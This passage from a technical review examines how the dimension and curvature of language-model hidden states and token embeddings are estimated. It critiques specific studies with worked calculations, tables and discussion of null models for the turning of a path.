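A stratified space consists of smooth pieces, called strata, which can have different dimensions. The flagpole and the lawn form such a space. The pole is one-dimensional, the lawn is two-dimensional, and there is no tangent space where they meet. According to *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026), an earlier study by Robinson's group found a stratified structure in token embeddings, with strata of varying dimension and curvature. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) notes that stratified spaces often lack the smoothness and positive reach that manifold methods assume.

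Measuring curvature near a junction can give a false result, for example where a straight line of hidden states extends out of a flat, two-dimensional surface. States near the junction vary in three directions, so a two-dimensional tangent space fitted there misses the variation along the line. That variation would be counted as curvature, although neither the line nor the surface is curved.

A single dimension for the whole space is also misleading. If half the states lie on a 12-dimensional piece and half on a 60-dimensional one, the logarithms average (1/12 + 1/60)/2 = 1/20. With ample data, the two-neighbour formula therefore gives 20, which is not the dimension of either piece.

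### Do contextual states form a manifold?

Mabrok accepts that raw embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis but argues that the transformer's processing creates a manifold from layer 1 onwards. He cites low estimates of dimension, low values on a measure of curvature, and the fact that his two estimators agree at every layer except layer 0.

A low dimension does not show that a set is smooth. The surface of a cone is two-dimensional but not smooth at its tip, and a mixture of strata with different dimensions can give an average estimate of 20. The agreement between the estimators adds little evidence, because both use ratios of neighbour distances and assume locally even density. Layer 0 is also a poor substitute for the tables that Robinson and colleagues tested, because Mabrok's sample there comes from running text. Common words recur in it, and their copies differ only by a vector that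 encodes position, so an odd estimate at that layer could have several causes.

Some evidence suggests that contextual states do not all have the same dimension. *Less is More* (2025) applied the two-neighbour formula to each state's 128 nearest neighbours, using 60,000 states from the last layer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The estimates varied widely between tokens. Sampling error alone would give them a standard deviation of about 9 per cent, and uneven density would add more. If the remaining variation is real, it conflicts with Mabrok's hypothesis of one connected manifold per layer, since a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. The variation does not show whether the separate regions are smooth.

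Mabrok expects folds or cusps where context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word. He suggests comparing dimension estimates at several neighbourhood sizes to detect a failure of the manifold hypothesis, but his reported results compare estimates only across layers and models.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a formal manifold test on a language model's hidden states. The nearest equivalent is *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025), which applied the same neighbour-counting idea to the internal states of a game-playing agent. It found clusters of different dimension, with higher dimensions near goal states and where the agent's choice of action seemed uncertain.

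The method of Robinson and colleagues works on any set of points, so researchers could apply it to hidden states one layer at a time, but they would need far more than 1,800 states. On an evenly filled 20-dimensional manifold, a ball that holds 1,800 states is only about 1.45 times as wide as a ball that holds one, which leaves almost no range of radii in which to detect a change in slope. A million states would raise that ratio to about two. Although an embedding table has a fixed number of points, researchers can collect more hidden states by running the model on new texts, including extra states around any state where the test suggests a corner.

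The researchers should draw neighbours from different texts, repeat the test on states of equal length, state the assumed reach, and correct for the total number of states tested. The test can reject a manifold but cannot confirm one. A non-rejection would be informative only if they also ran the test on artificial data with the same size, dimension and noise, and showed that it detects deliberately placed corners and junctions.

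## Estimating curvature from neighbouring hidden states

After choosing a dimension for the tangent space, a researcher can estimate how the cloud of states curves near a given state. One method measures how much of the neighbours' variance lies outside the tangent space. Another measures how fast the tangent space turns from one state to the next. Both respond to extrinsic curvature. A third method counts the states within a growing radius and is meant to estimate intrinsic curvature. All three can work well on curves and surfaces with many clean samples. At about 20 dimensions, where Mabrok's estimates of the dimension of hidden states peak, the errors can easily exceed the curvature.

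### Variance outside a flat patch

The simplest procedure finds the m states nearest to a chosen state, subtracts their mean, and takes their top n principal components as the tangent plane. The residual is the share of variance outside this plane, and it is zero for a flat, noise-free patch of dimension n.

The residual depends on the width of the neighbourhood as well as the curvature. Suppose the states are evenly spread along an arc of a circle of radius R, reaching a distance s on either side of the chosen state. At a distance x along the tangent line, the arc has risen by about x²/(2R). The variance of x is about s²/3 and the variance of the height is about s⁴/(45R²), so the residual is about s²/(15R²). It is 0.00067 when s is a tenth of R and 0.017 when s is half of R, so making the neighbourhood five times wider on the same circle makes the residual 25 times larger.

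The residual also depends on dimension. For a patch of radius s on an n-dimensional sphere of radius R, the same calculation gives a residual of s²/((n+2)(n+4)R²), which is s²/(528R²) when n is 20. For the same s and R, the residual is about 35 times smaller on a 20-dimensional sphere than on a circle. Comparing raw residuals between two layers is misleading if the layers differ in dimension or in the spacing of their states.

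Widening the neighbourhood increases curvature's contribution to the residual as s² but reduces the contribution of noise as 1/s². If the arc with R = 1 and s = 0.1 lies in a space of 1,600 coordinates, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is added in every direction, about a third of the variance lies outside the tangent line when data are ample, nearly all of it from noise. A residual at a single neighbourhood size can't separate noise from curvature, but plotting the residual against s can help.

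The raw residual is therefore only a proxy for curvature. *Curvature of point clouds through principal component analysis* (2021) modifies principal component analysis to define a curvature for point sets and gives theoretical support for the definition.

### Mabrok's residuals

Mabrok computed residuals for the hidden states of his six models and found values of order 10⁻⁵ at every layer. He concludes that the manifold is close to its tangent plane and that its local geometry is broadly stable through the network. However, his comparison of the three larger models plots a "curvature decay" from layer 1 and lists a total reduction factor for each, so it is unclear how large a change he counts as stable.

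Taken at face value, a residual of 10⁻⁵ means that the typical distance from the plane is the square root of 10⁻⁵, or about 0.3 per cent, of the neighbourhood's typical spread. Both noise and bending would have to be very small.

A small residual can also result from fitting the plane to too few states. Any m states vary in at most m − 1 directions around their mean, so a plane of m − 1 or more dimensions leaves no residual, whatever the shape of the data. The residual is still far too low if m exceeds the plane's dimension by only a few. For example, if states varied equally in all 1,600 directions of GPT-2 XL's space, a 20-dimensional plane would miss 99 per cent of their variance. But a plane fitted to 25 of these states would appear to miss only about a seventh, and one fitted to 21 would appear to miss none.

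Mabrok states neither the number of neighbours nor the dimension of the plane, so readers can't rule this out. He also had only about 1,800 states per layer. If these evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, the 18 states nearest the centre, 1 per cent of the total, would reach 79 per cent of the way to the edge (0.01^(1/20) = 0.79). They would vary in at most 17 directions, fewer than the ball's 20. To leave one direction outside a 20-dimensional plane, he would need 22 states, which would reach slightly farther. So no choice of m keeps the neighbourhood small and still includes enough states to fit the plane.

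A few directions with very large variance could also lower the residual, since the plane would capture them and leave only a tiny share of the total variance. Mabrok's result is consistent with a smooth, nearly flat manifold but is weak evidence for one. Repeating the calculation on artificial states with the same number of points and the same variances, but no manifold, would show how much of the apparent flatness comes from the method.

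### The turning of the tangent plane

A researcher can estimate the second fundamental form, the rate at which the tangent space turns, by fitting a plane at each of two neighbouring states and dividing the angle between the planes by the distance between the states. To find the angle, the researcher stores each plane as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors and multiplies the transpose of one matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles between the planes. On a circle of radius 1, two states 0.1 apart have tangent lines 0.1 radians apart, so the singular value is 0.995 and the estimated turning rate is 1.

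Errors in the fitted planes matter more when the states are closer together. Suppose the data are flat, but each fitted line is off by a random angle with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians. If the errors are independent, the angle between two such lines is typically about 0.07 radians. For states 0.1 apart, this gives a turning rate of 0.7 radians per unit distance, as if the data lay on a circle of radius 1.4. Using states that are farther apart reduces this error but averages the curvature over a longer distance.

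Even a little noise can spoil a curvature estimate. In *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds*, Hickok and Blumberg (2023) report that an earlier method, which computes scalar curvature from the second fundamental form, gave the wrong sign on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface, when noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 was added. They attribute the method's sensitivity to its reliance on estimated tangent spaces.

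Mabrok reports that the size of the second fundamental form "remains bounded" across layers, and takes this to confirm a condition in one of his theorems. But any finite sample of distinct states gives finite values, so boundedness in the sample proves little. The condition also concerns the boundaries between tokens, which are the sets of states at which the model's top two tokens tie. It limits how sharply these boundaries bend within the manifold, and they can bend sharply even if the manifold itself curves gently.

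### Fitting a quadratic surface

The natural next step after a tangent plane is to fit a curved surface. Let x₁ to xₙ be a state's coordinates in the tangent plane, and let y be its height above the plane in one perpendicular direction. The researcher fits

y ≈ ½ Σ αᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

by least squares and repeats the fit for every perpendicular direction. The coefficients αᵢⱼ are the entries of the second fundamental form. On a circle of radius R, where y is about x²/(2R), the only coefficient is 1/R, the usual curvature.

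Jones (2024), in *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*, sets out how Gauss's equation turns these coefficients into scalar curvature:

S = Σ (αᵢᵢαⱼⱼ − αᵢⱼ²),

where the sum runs over every i and j and over every perpendicular direction. For a two-dimensional surface with height (ax₁² + bx₂²)/2, this is 2ab, which is positive for a bowl. A saddle rises one way and falls the other, so if a = 1/R and b = −1/R, then S = −2/R². Scalar curvature can therefore be negative, and small discs on a negatively curved surface have more area than flat discs of the same radius.

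Fitting a quadratic in 20 dimensions takes at least 231 neighbours, even without noise, because the quadratic has 231 coefficients: 210 for the squares and products, 20 for the slopes and one constant. The slopes and the constant are needed because the estimated plane is never exactly tangent. If 1,800 states evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, the 231 nearest the centre would extend 90 per cent of the way to the edge. The ball would need about 240 million states for 231 of them to lie within half its radius.

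The accuracy of a curvature estimate also depends on how smooth the surface is. *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation* (2017) studies estimators that fit polynomials to neighbourhoods of size h. On a surface with q continuous derivatives and very little noise, the error in curvature has an upper bound proportional to h^(q−2). If q is 3, halving the neighbourhood halves the bound. If q is only 2, shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't lower the bound, and no estimator can be reliably accurate over all such surfaces, even though each has a well-defined curvature. The number of coordinates in the surrounding space doesn't affect the rate, so the 1,600 coordinates of a GPT-2 XL state are less of an obstacle than the 20 dimensions of the cloud.

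Some methods estimate the second fundamental form without fitting heights. *Efficient Weingarten Map and Curvature Estimation on Manifolds* (2019) estimates the Weingarten map, which describes how directions perpendicular to the surface turn as one moves along it. This map carries the same information as the second fundamental form, and all the usual curvatures can be computed from it.

### The growth of volume with radius

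Volume growth gives curvature without a tangent plane. Let V(r) be the volume of the part of an n-dimensional manifold within a distance r of a state, measured along the manifold, and let vₙ be the volume of a flat n-dimensional ball of radius 1. For small r,

V(r) ≈ vₙrⁿ [1 − S r²/(6(n+2))].

On a sphere of radius 1, n and S are both 2, so the bracket is 1 − r²/12. At r = 0.5, the formula gives a disc 2.1 per cent smaller than a flat disc of the same radius, which matches the true area.

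Hickok and Blumberg use this formula to estimate S. They start from distances along the surface, which can be approximated by linking nearby points and adding up the lengths of the links. They estimate the dimension n, then the density around each point. To estimate the volume within a given radius, they add up 1/density over the points inside it, so that points in crowded regions count for less, and divide by the number of other points in the sample. Finally, they divide each volume by vₙrⁿ, fit a quadratic to the ratios for several radii, and multiply its coefficient of r² by −6(n+2) to obtain S.

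The estimate provably converges to the true curvature as the sample grows, if the radii are suitable and the errors in distance shrink to zero. In tests, it was accurate on surfaces of constant curvature, especially low-dimensional ones. It was inaccurate where curvature varied quickly or reached an extreme, as on parts of a torus, but it still gave the right sign and correctly showed where curvature was higher or lower.

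The estimate is much harder in high dimensions. The variance of the measured volume ratio scales as 1/(N rⁿ), where N is the sample size, r the radius and n the dimension, so halving the radius in 20 dimensions multiplies the variance by about a million. The effect of curvature is also small. On a 20-dimensional sphere of radius R, the volume shortfall is 2.9 per cent at r = 0.1R. Measuring a volume to within 1 per cent by counting requires about 10,000 states inside that radius, more than five times as many as Mabrok had in a whole layer.

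An error in the dimension can change the sign of the estimated curvature. Between r = 0.1R and r = 0.2R on the same sphere, the ratio of curved to flat volume falls by about 9 per cent. If the researcher divides by r^19.5 instead of r^20, the ratio rises by about 29 per cent, and the sphere appears to have negative curvature. This error of half a dimension is small compared with the gap between Mabrok's two estimators, which differ by 4 to 8 dimensions at their peaks.

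### Negative curvature in token embeddings

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, applied volume growth to the embedding tables of three models, not to contextual hidden states. As in the manifold test described earlier, they counted the tokens within a radius r of each token and estimated the dimension from the slope of the log count against log r. They assumed that the tokens were spread roughly evenly and calculated the curvature from how the log counts deviated from a fitted straight line. They separated tokens containing a numeric character from the rest.

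| Model | Tokens | Number | Median dimension | Median scalar curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Non-numeric | 48,563 | 498 | −63 |
| GPT-2 | Numeric | 1,694 | 15.8 | −2.39 |
| Llemma 7B | Non-numeric | 31,972 | 10.5 | −169 |
| Llemma 7B | Numeric | 44 | 6.84 | −170 |
| Mistral 7B | Non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.64 | −5,036 |
| Mistral 7B | Numeric | 31 | 2.83 | −5,693 |

Scalar curvature depends on the scale of the vectors, which can differ between models, so Mistral's value could be 80 times more extreme than GPT-2's even if the two sets of embeddings had the same shape. For example, making every Llemma embedding 5.5 times shorter would change its curvature from −169 to about −5,000 without changing the shape. To compare the models, one would need to multiply each curvature by the square of a typical distance between embeddings in that model's table.

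Dimension causes a similar problem within GPT-2. Its numeric tokens have a much lower estimated dimension, n, which accounts for nearly all of the flatness that Robinson, Dey and Sweet attribute to the piece of the space those tokens lie on. The last step of their calculation multiplies by n + 2, which has a median of 500 for the non-numeric tokens and 17.8 for the numeric ones. The median curvatures differ by a factor of 26, but after division by n + 2 the two groups have almost the same value, about −0.13. The high dimension of the non-numeric tokens is itself doubtful, since Quemy found that a minority of short vectors accounts for most of the high estimates in GPT-2's table.

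The fitting procedure can also make the curvature estimate sensitive to noise. Departures from a least-squares line always average zero, so if the curvature calculation uses the same radii as the line, its result depends almost entirely on a final division by r². That division gives extra weight to the smallest radii, which contain the fewest tokens and so have the noisiest counts. The fits also began at the 10th nearest token in GPT-2, but at about the 100th in Llemma and the 150th in Mistral, because the tokens closer than that were all at the same distance. According to the study, rounding of the coordinates may be responsible, and the best range "depends delicately" on the individual curves.

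### Straight-line distance in a formula for surface distance

The volume formula requires distance along the surface, but Robinson, Dey and Sweet used straight-line distance between embeddings. On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by a straight-line distance t are about t + t³/24 apart along the circle. The arc within straight-line distance t of a point therefore has length of about 2t(1 + t²/24). For n = 1, the volume formula gives 2t(1 − St²/18), and matching the two gives S = −18/24 = −0.75, whereas the true value is zero.

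On a sphere of radius 1, the area within straight-line distance t of a point is exactly πt², the same as the area of a flat disc of radius t. The formula therefore gives S = 0, although the true value is 2.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet derive both of these values in their appendix and say that the formula doesn't strictly apply to straight-line distance. They argue that the result is still geometrically meaningful, though not necessarily as scalar curvature. But in their main results, they treat the token values as scalar curvature and conclude that the token space is negatively curved.

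A rule for other surfaces, which the study does not give, follows from combining the volume formula with an expansion in Bernas and colleagues. In a direction where the surface turns at rate √κ, a straight-line distance t reaches about t(1 + κt²/24) along the surface. Let B be the sum of the squares of all the coefficients αᵢⱼ, over every perpendicular direction. Averaged over directions, κ is (3B + S)/(n(n+2)). The longer reach therefore increases the volume by a fraction (3B + S)t²/(24(n+2)), while the surface's own curvature reduces it by 4St²/(24(n+2)). Reading the net change as curvature gives

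apparent S = ¾(S − B).

The rule reproduces the two values above, since B is 1 for the circle and 2 for the sphere. For a tube of radius R, which is intrinsically flat, it gives −0.75/R². Any surface that is intrinsically flat but bends in the surrounding space likewise appears to have negative curvature. GPT-2's median of −63 could come from an intrinsically flat surface with B = 84, or from a positively curved one with a larger B, so the negative values in the table don't establish the sign of the intrinsic curvature.

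The study's tests on known shapes show how large the other errors can be, even in one or two dimensions.

| Shape | Distance | True scalar curvature | Value expected from the formula | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, radius 1 | Along the curve | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.08 |
| Circle, radius 1 | Straight line | 0 | −0.75 | −1.29 | −2.05 to −0.49 |
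| Sphere, radius 1 | Along the surface | 2 | 2 | 2.04 | 1.71 to 2.41 |
| Sphere, radius 1 | Straight line | 2 | 0 | −0.91 | −2.87 to 1.05 |
| Flat disc, radius 1/2 | Straight line | 0 | 0 | 15.7 | −65 to 117 |

Robinson, Dey and Sweet take these results as support for the method because the middle half of the estimates always includes the expected value. That is a lenient test for the disc, because the estimates are too scattered to distinguish it from a sphere of the same radius, which has a scalar curvature of 8. Part of the problem is that a growing circle near the rim of a disc soon extends past the edge, and the missing area looks like positive curvature. An embedding table or a sample of hidden states may have many such edges, and in high dimensions most of an evenly filled region lies close to its boundary.

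### Uneven density and hidden curvature

Counting states measures volume only if their density is constant or the researcher corrects for its variation. In a flat 20-dimensional cloud with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, density falls with distance from the centre, so the count around the centre grows more slowly than volume. Without a correction, the formula gives a scalar curvature of 60 at the centre, 0 at a distance of √20 (about 4.5), where states typically lie, and −48 at a distance of 6. The nonzero values come entirely from changes in density.

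A density correction helps only if the density estimates are accurate. Estimating density requires many states in a small region, so it runs into the same shortage of neighbours as estimating curvature. Sampling more texts will not by itself even out the density, because common contexts will still contribute more states than rare ones.

Bernas and colleagues describe another way sampling can affect curvature estimates. In their model, each token has an ideal position on a smooth surface, and its observed vectors scatter around that position. A displacement of size t along the surface lifts the vector off the tangent plane by an amount proportional to t², so the variance along the plane scales as t² and the variance off it as t⁴. Halving the scatter cuts the share of variance off the plane to a quarter, although the surface hasn't changed. Frequent tokens, whose embeddings scatter less during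 training, would therefore appear to lie on flatter patches than rare ones.

They also calculate which directions are over-represented among states at a fixed straight-line distance from the centre. Their formula has one term for extrinsic bending and one for Ricci curvature, which breaks scalar curvature down by direction. They conclude that both terms favour the more curved directions, but the sign of the Ricci term appears to be wrong. On a sphere of radius 1, a circle of small radius r has a circumference of about 2πr(1 − r²/6), so positive curvature leaves less room for states, but their volume formula has a plus sign. With a minus sign, the two terms have opposite effects wherever Ricci curvature is positive. On a 20-dimensional unit sphere, the combined coefficient of t² changes from about +4.1 to −2.25.

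The main argument still holds after this correction. Both terms are multiplied by the same factor, which goes to zero as the states crowd towards the centre, so tight sampling hides curvature whatever the sign. However, the argument has not been tested on curvature estimates. The paper's experiments examined whether training gradients line up with the main directions of the model's activations, and did not measure the curvature of a known surface under different amounts of crowding.

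### Estimates from random walks

All the methods described so far use a sharp cut-off, so a state counts fully as a neighbour or not at all. A small disturbance can move a state across the cut-off and change the result. Jones argues that this makes such methods fragile, and that choosing a neighbourhood size means trading precision against resistance to noise. His alternative, diffusion geometry, gives every pair of points a weight that falls smoothly with distance.

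The weight for two points a distance D apart is exp(−D²/ε), where ε sets the width of the neighbourhood. Jones uses a version that adjusts the width to the local density and chooses ε automatically. After normalisation, the weights become the probabilities of a random walk from point to point. On a smooth surface, many short steps of this walk approximate the spread of heat. The rate at which heat spreads defines an operator called the Laplacian, written Δ, and from it Jones recovers the angles and lengths of gradients:

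∇f·∇h = ½(fΔh + hΔf − Δ(fh)).

On a straight line, if f and h both equal the position x and Δ is minus the second derivative, the right-hand side is ½(0 + 0 + 2) = 1, which is the square of the slope of x. Applying the formula to the coordinates of the points gives the tangent spaces. A further calculation gives the coordinates' second derivatives along the surface, which make up the second fundamental form. The scalar curvature then follows from Gauss's equation.

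Jones reports that this method performs about as well as existing ones on dense, clean data and much better on sparse or noisy data. He tested it only on manifolds of up to three dimensions, and argues that curvature estimates robust to noise are unrealistic much beyond that. In his illustration, 50 points are enough to identify a circle through considerable noise, but similar confidence would take perhaps 2,500 points for a sphere and 125,000 for its three-dimensional counterpart. At that rate, 20 dimensions would require 50²⁰ points, or about 10³⁴. This is only a rule of thumb, and a rough average over the whole cloud would need fewer points. It is still a strong objection to pointwise curvature values for hidden states, because no amount of extra text could supply that many points.

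*Diffusion Curvature for Estimating Local Curvature in High Dimensional Data* (2022) uses a simpler random-walk method, which starts a walk at a point and measures how quickly the volume it reaches grows. Slower growth gives a higher score, so positively curved regions score higher than flat or negatively curved ones. The score is always positive, as Hickok and Blumberg note, so it can be used to rank regions by curvature but not to tell whether a given region is shaped more like a bowl or a saddle.

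Researchers have already run random walks on hidden states, though not to measure curvature. The web article *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* took 3,000 states from Llama 3.1 70B, scaled them to equal length, and connected each one to its 64 nearest neighbours. It then used a random walk to map the states and compare their arrangement with the one found by principal component analysis. Such a map depends only on the broad pattern of connections, so it is easier to estimate than curvature, which depends on small departures from flatness.

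The most promising targets for estimating curvature are sets of states that vary in only one to three ways, such as states for the same sentence with a single number or date changed. A few thousand examples can cover such a set densely, and a researcher can repeat the estimate at several neighbourhood sizes. For a whole layer, a comparison between two groups of states is easier to defend than an absolute value. Both groups should have the same number of states, number of neighbours and plane dimension, and their scale and density should match as closely as possible. A difference in the residual could still reflect noise or manifold dimension, so the researcher should estimate each of these separately for both groups.

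## Measuring how the path of hidden states bends

Estimating the curvature of a cloud around one hidden state can take hundreds of neighbours, but three states are enough to calculate how much a path bends. The result is harder to interpret than to calculate. Three unrelated hidden states typically give a turn of 120 degrees, so even a turn of 100 degrees is smaller than expected by chance.

### The angle between steps

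Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the hidden states of three successive tokens at one layer. The path takes the step v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and then the step v₂ = x₃ − x₂. Token-path curvature is the angle θ between these steps:

cos θ = v₁·v₂ / (|v₁||v₂|)

For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), the steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are 1 and √2, so cos θ is about 0.71 and the path turns by 45 degrees. A path that turns by 0 degrees continues straight, and one that turns by 180 degrees reverses direction.

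Some researchers use one minus the cosine, which ranges from 0 for a straight path to 2 for a reversal and is 0.29 here. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which tracks a model's state from one turn of a conversation to the next, defines "temporal curvature" as the cosine itself, so a straight path has the highest "curvature" and lower values mean more bending.

Calculating the turn at a token requires the next token's state, which doesn't exist yet when the model is predicting that token. King and colleagues therefore average the last three completed turns, which involve the current token's state and the four before it. They chose three because longer averages did not improve their predictions of next-token entropy.

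### Menger curvature

Menger curvature, unlike an angle, depends on the size of the steps. It is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through the three points, and it equals four times the area of the triangle they form divided by the product of its side lengths. In the example, the area is 0.5 and the sides are 1, √2 and √5, so the Menger curvature is 2/√10, or 0.63. Doubling all the coordinates leaves the angle at 45 degrees but halves the Menger curvature to 0.32.

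Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose this measure in *The Geometry of Reasoning* because it reflects both angle and distance. Their paths follow a model's representation of an argument as steps are added. The sensitivity to distance is a drawback when the scale of the states changes, as it does between layers and between models.

Menger curvature also doesn't distinguish a full reversal from a straight path. It equals 2 sin θ divided by the distance from the first point to the last, where θ is the angle by which the path turns, and the sine is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees. For example, a path that goes from 0 to 3 on a line and then back to 1 turns by 180 degrees, but its Menger curvature is zero. Turns of more than 90 degrees are common among hidden states, so the angle is worth reporting as well.

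### The turn that chance produces

Independent random vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so any two are about the same distance apart. Three such states form a nearly equilateral triangle with angles of about 60 degrees. A path along two of its sides therefore turns by about 180 − 60 = 120 degrees.

The algebra shows where the extra turning comes from. If the states are perpendicular and have length 1, then

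v₁·v₂ = (x₂ − x₁)·(x₃ − x₂) = −x₂·x₂ = −1,

since all the other products are zero. Each step has length √2, so cos θ = −1/2. The minus sign arises because both steps involve x₂: the path moves towards x₂ and then away from it. Adding the same vector to every state changes nothing, because it cancels in the steps, so a shared direction in the states does not affect the result.

In a random walk, by contrast, the steps are independent rather than the states, so consecutive steps are nearly perpendicular and the path turns by about 90 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the same two angles in another setting, with 90 degrees for independent directions and 120 degrees for three vectors of similar length that sum to zero, such as the sides of a roughly equilateral triangle followed all the way round.

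Unequal lengths change the turn expected by chance. For three successive perpendicular states with lengths a, b and c, measured from their common mean, the turn θ is given by cos θ = −b²/√((a² + b²)(b² + c²)). Lengths of 1, 2 and 1 give a turn of 143 degrees, while lengths of 2, 1 and 2 give 102. A token with an unusually short vector would therefore appear to lie on a straighter part of the path, whatever its meaning. Frequent tokens tend to have such vectors in the embeddings.

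Attention also mixes earlier tokens into each state, so hidden states are rarely independent. If each state has cosine ρ with the previous one and is otherwise random, the cosine of the turn is −(1 − ρ)/2. The turn is therefore 120 degrees when ρ is 0, 104 degrees when ρ is 0.5, and close to 90 degrees as ρ approaches 1. If each state is instead the average of two random vectors, one for its own token and one for the token before, successive steps have no vector in common and the turn is 90 degrees. If a second layer averages neighbouring states again, the turn falls to 76 degrees.

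The table lists these values and the ratio of each path's total length to the distance between its ends, a common measure of how indirect the whole path is.

| Artificial path of 12 steps | Turn | Length divided by end-to-end distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° | 1 |
| Averages of two neighbours, averaged again | 76° | 6.9 |
| Averages of two neighbouring random vectors | 90° | 8.5 |
| Random walk with equal steps | 90° | 3.5 |
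| Cosine of 0.8 with the last state, otherwise random | 96° | 5.6 |
| Independent states | 120° | 12 |

The two measures can rank paths differently. The twice-averaged path turns less at each step than the random walk, but it has a higher ratio because it keeps drifting back.

### How the wrong null model creates a finding

When GPT-2 XL's hidden states are shuffled, the path through them turns by about 120 degrees, compared with the 90 degrees expected of a random walk. For independent directions in 1,600 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√1,600, or 0.025, so the shuffled states' cosine of −0.5 is 20 standard deviations below zero. A researcher who used the random walk as the baseline would therefore report extremely sharp turning in data with no order. Conversely, a researcher who compared a random walk with shuffled states would conclude that the path had been straightened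 by 30 degrees.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that direction barely persists from one word to the next at the layer used for prediction, and describes each word there as "effectively a fresh computation". If persistence is the cosine between successive steps, unrelated states would give −0.5. A value near zero would instead mean that each state carries over something from the last.

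The choice of null also affects how to interpret the straightening that Hosseini and Fedorenko found. King and colleagues describe curvature in early layers as near chance. If the early states are close to independent, chance is about 120 degrees, so a reduction of 20 degrees leaves turns of about 100 degrees in the straightest layers, and each step would still tend to reverse the last slightly. A step tends to continue in the direction of the last only when turns are below 90 degrees, and even these can arise without any prediction, as in the doubly averaged path.

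Two controls make it unlikely that simple averaging accounts for all of the straightening. King and colleagues found that in Pythia-2.8B before training, curvature was about as high in every layer as in the embeddings, so the architecture alone does not straighten the path. Training could still teach the layers to average neighbouring tokens, but averaging would straighten random text too. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested 600 passages in Gemma-2-27B and found that straightening grew through the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25, and was weaker for random text. This second control is imperfect because a trained model may attend differently to random text.

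Shuffling is still a good way to test whether order matters. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps of each argument, the similarity in curvature between arguments with the same logical form collapsed.

### Longer paths look less direct

In a random walk, the squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, a property that *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) uses to recognise such walks. The length of the path also grows in proportion to the number of steps. After n equal steps, the ratio of length to end-to-end distance is therefore about √n, which is 10 for 100 steps and 20 for 400. A longer path has a higher ratio even if it moves in the same way.

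Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured directness, the inverse of the ratio, while models wrote out solutions to 500 programming problems. In six models trained to reason at length before answering, harder problems had less direct paths, with a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. But the models also wrote more on harder problems. After Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of directness that a regression on the logarithm of length could predict, the median correlation reversed to +0.41. The size of the corrected value also depends on the form of the correction, and directness was less stable under two of the four forms they tried.

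The measured angle also depends on the spacing of the recorded states, so two studies can get different angles from the same path. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the state at every tenth token. If successive states have cosine 0.8 and are otherwise random, the path turns by 96 degrees when measured at every token and by 117 degrees when measured at every tenth.

### Paths through the layers

Layer-path curvature uses the same formula, but the steps are the updates that successive layers add to one token's state.

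The path through the layers is straight only if every layer moves the hidden state in the same direction. There is little reason to expect this, because each layer has its own weights and receives an input that earlier layers have already changed. If the updates are unrelated, the path behaves like the random walk described above. Whatever the text, such a path turns by about 90 degrees at each step, and over 12 layers its length is about 3.5 times the distance between its ends.

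Di Sipio and colleagues tried to show that real layer paths bend in ways that chance can't explain. They ran 12 models, all BERT or related to it, on 100 English sentences and followed one noun or verb from each sentence through the layers. For each word, they also generated 1,000 synthetic paths with the same step lengths but random directions. They counted angles below 80 degrees as "flat" and those above 100 as "sharp", and computed the ratio of each path's length to its end-to-end distance. The table shows five of the models.

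| Model | Angles measured | Flat | Sharp | Ratio | Ratio in synthetic paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 500 | 193 | 0 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| BERT base | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa base | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT large | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| RoBERTa large | 2,300 | 563 | 23 | 5.05 | 4.62 |

The synthetic paths had almost no flat or sharp angles. Di Sipio and colleagues take the models' paths as evidence of a curved embedding space. However, their statistical test adds the flat and sharp angles together, so a perfectly straight path would get the highest possible score. In DistilRoBERTa, all the unusual angles are flat, so its path is straighter than expected by chance.

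The synthetic paths are also a weak baseline. Di Sipio and colleagues say that they account for anisotropy, but the random directions are spread evenly over the whole space. With 768 coordinates, an angle below 80 or above 100 degrees is nearly five standard deviations from the average, so the synthetic paths will have almost none. Real updates may be concentrated in far fewer directions. If they varied at random in only 100 equally important directions, about 90 of 1,100 angles would fall outside that range, twice the 45 found in BERT base.

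Normalisation could also explain the higher ratios. BERT and its relatives normalise the running state itself in every layer, which keeps the states at similar lengths. A path confined in this way can't drift as far as a random walk, so its ends stay closer together and its ratio is higher. The artificial path in which each state has cosine 0.8 with the previous one is also confined. Over 12 steps it has a ratio of 5.6, close to BERT's 5.29, and it turns by 96 degrees at each step, which counts as neither flat nor sharp. BERT's path need not be random, but a fair null would have to keep the states at their measured lengths and preserve the similarity between neighbouring layers.

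The results also vary more than the summary suggests. According to the caption to the statistical results, every p-value is below 0.005, but for a small version of DeBERTa the p-value was 1.00, and the ratio was 0.10 lower than in the synthetic paths. In the large version of ALBERT, another relative of BERT, 10 per cent of angles were sharp for the separate sentences, compared with 41 per cent for the words of the opening paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*.

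### What many layer paths have in common

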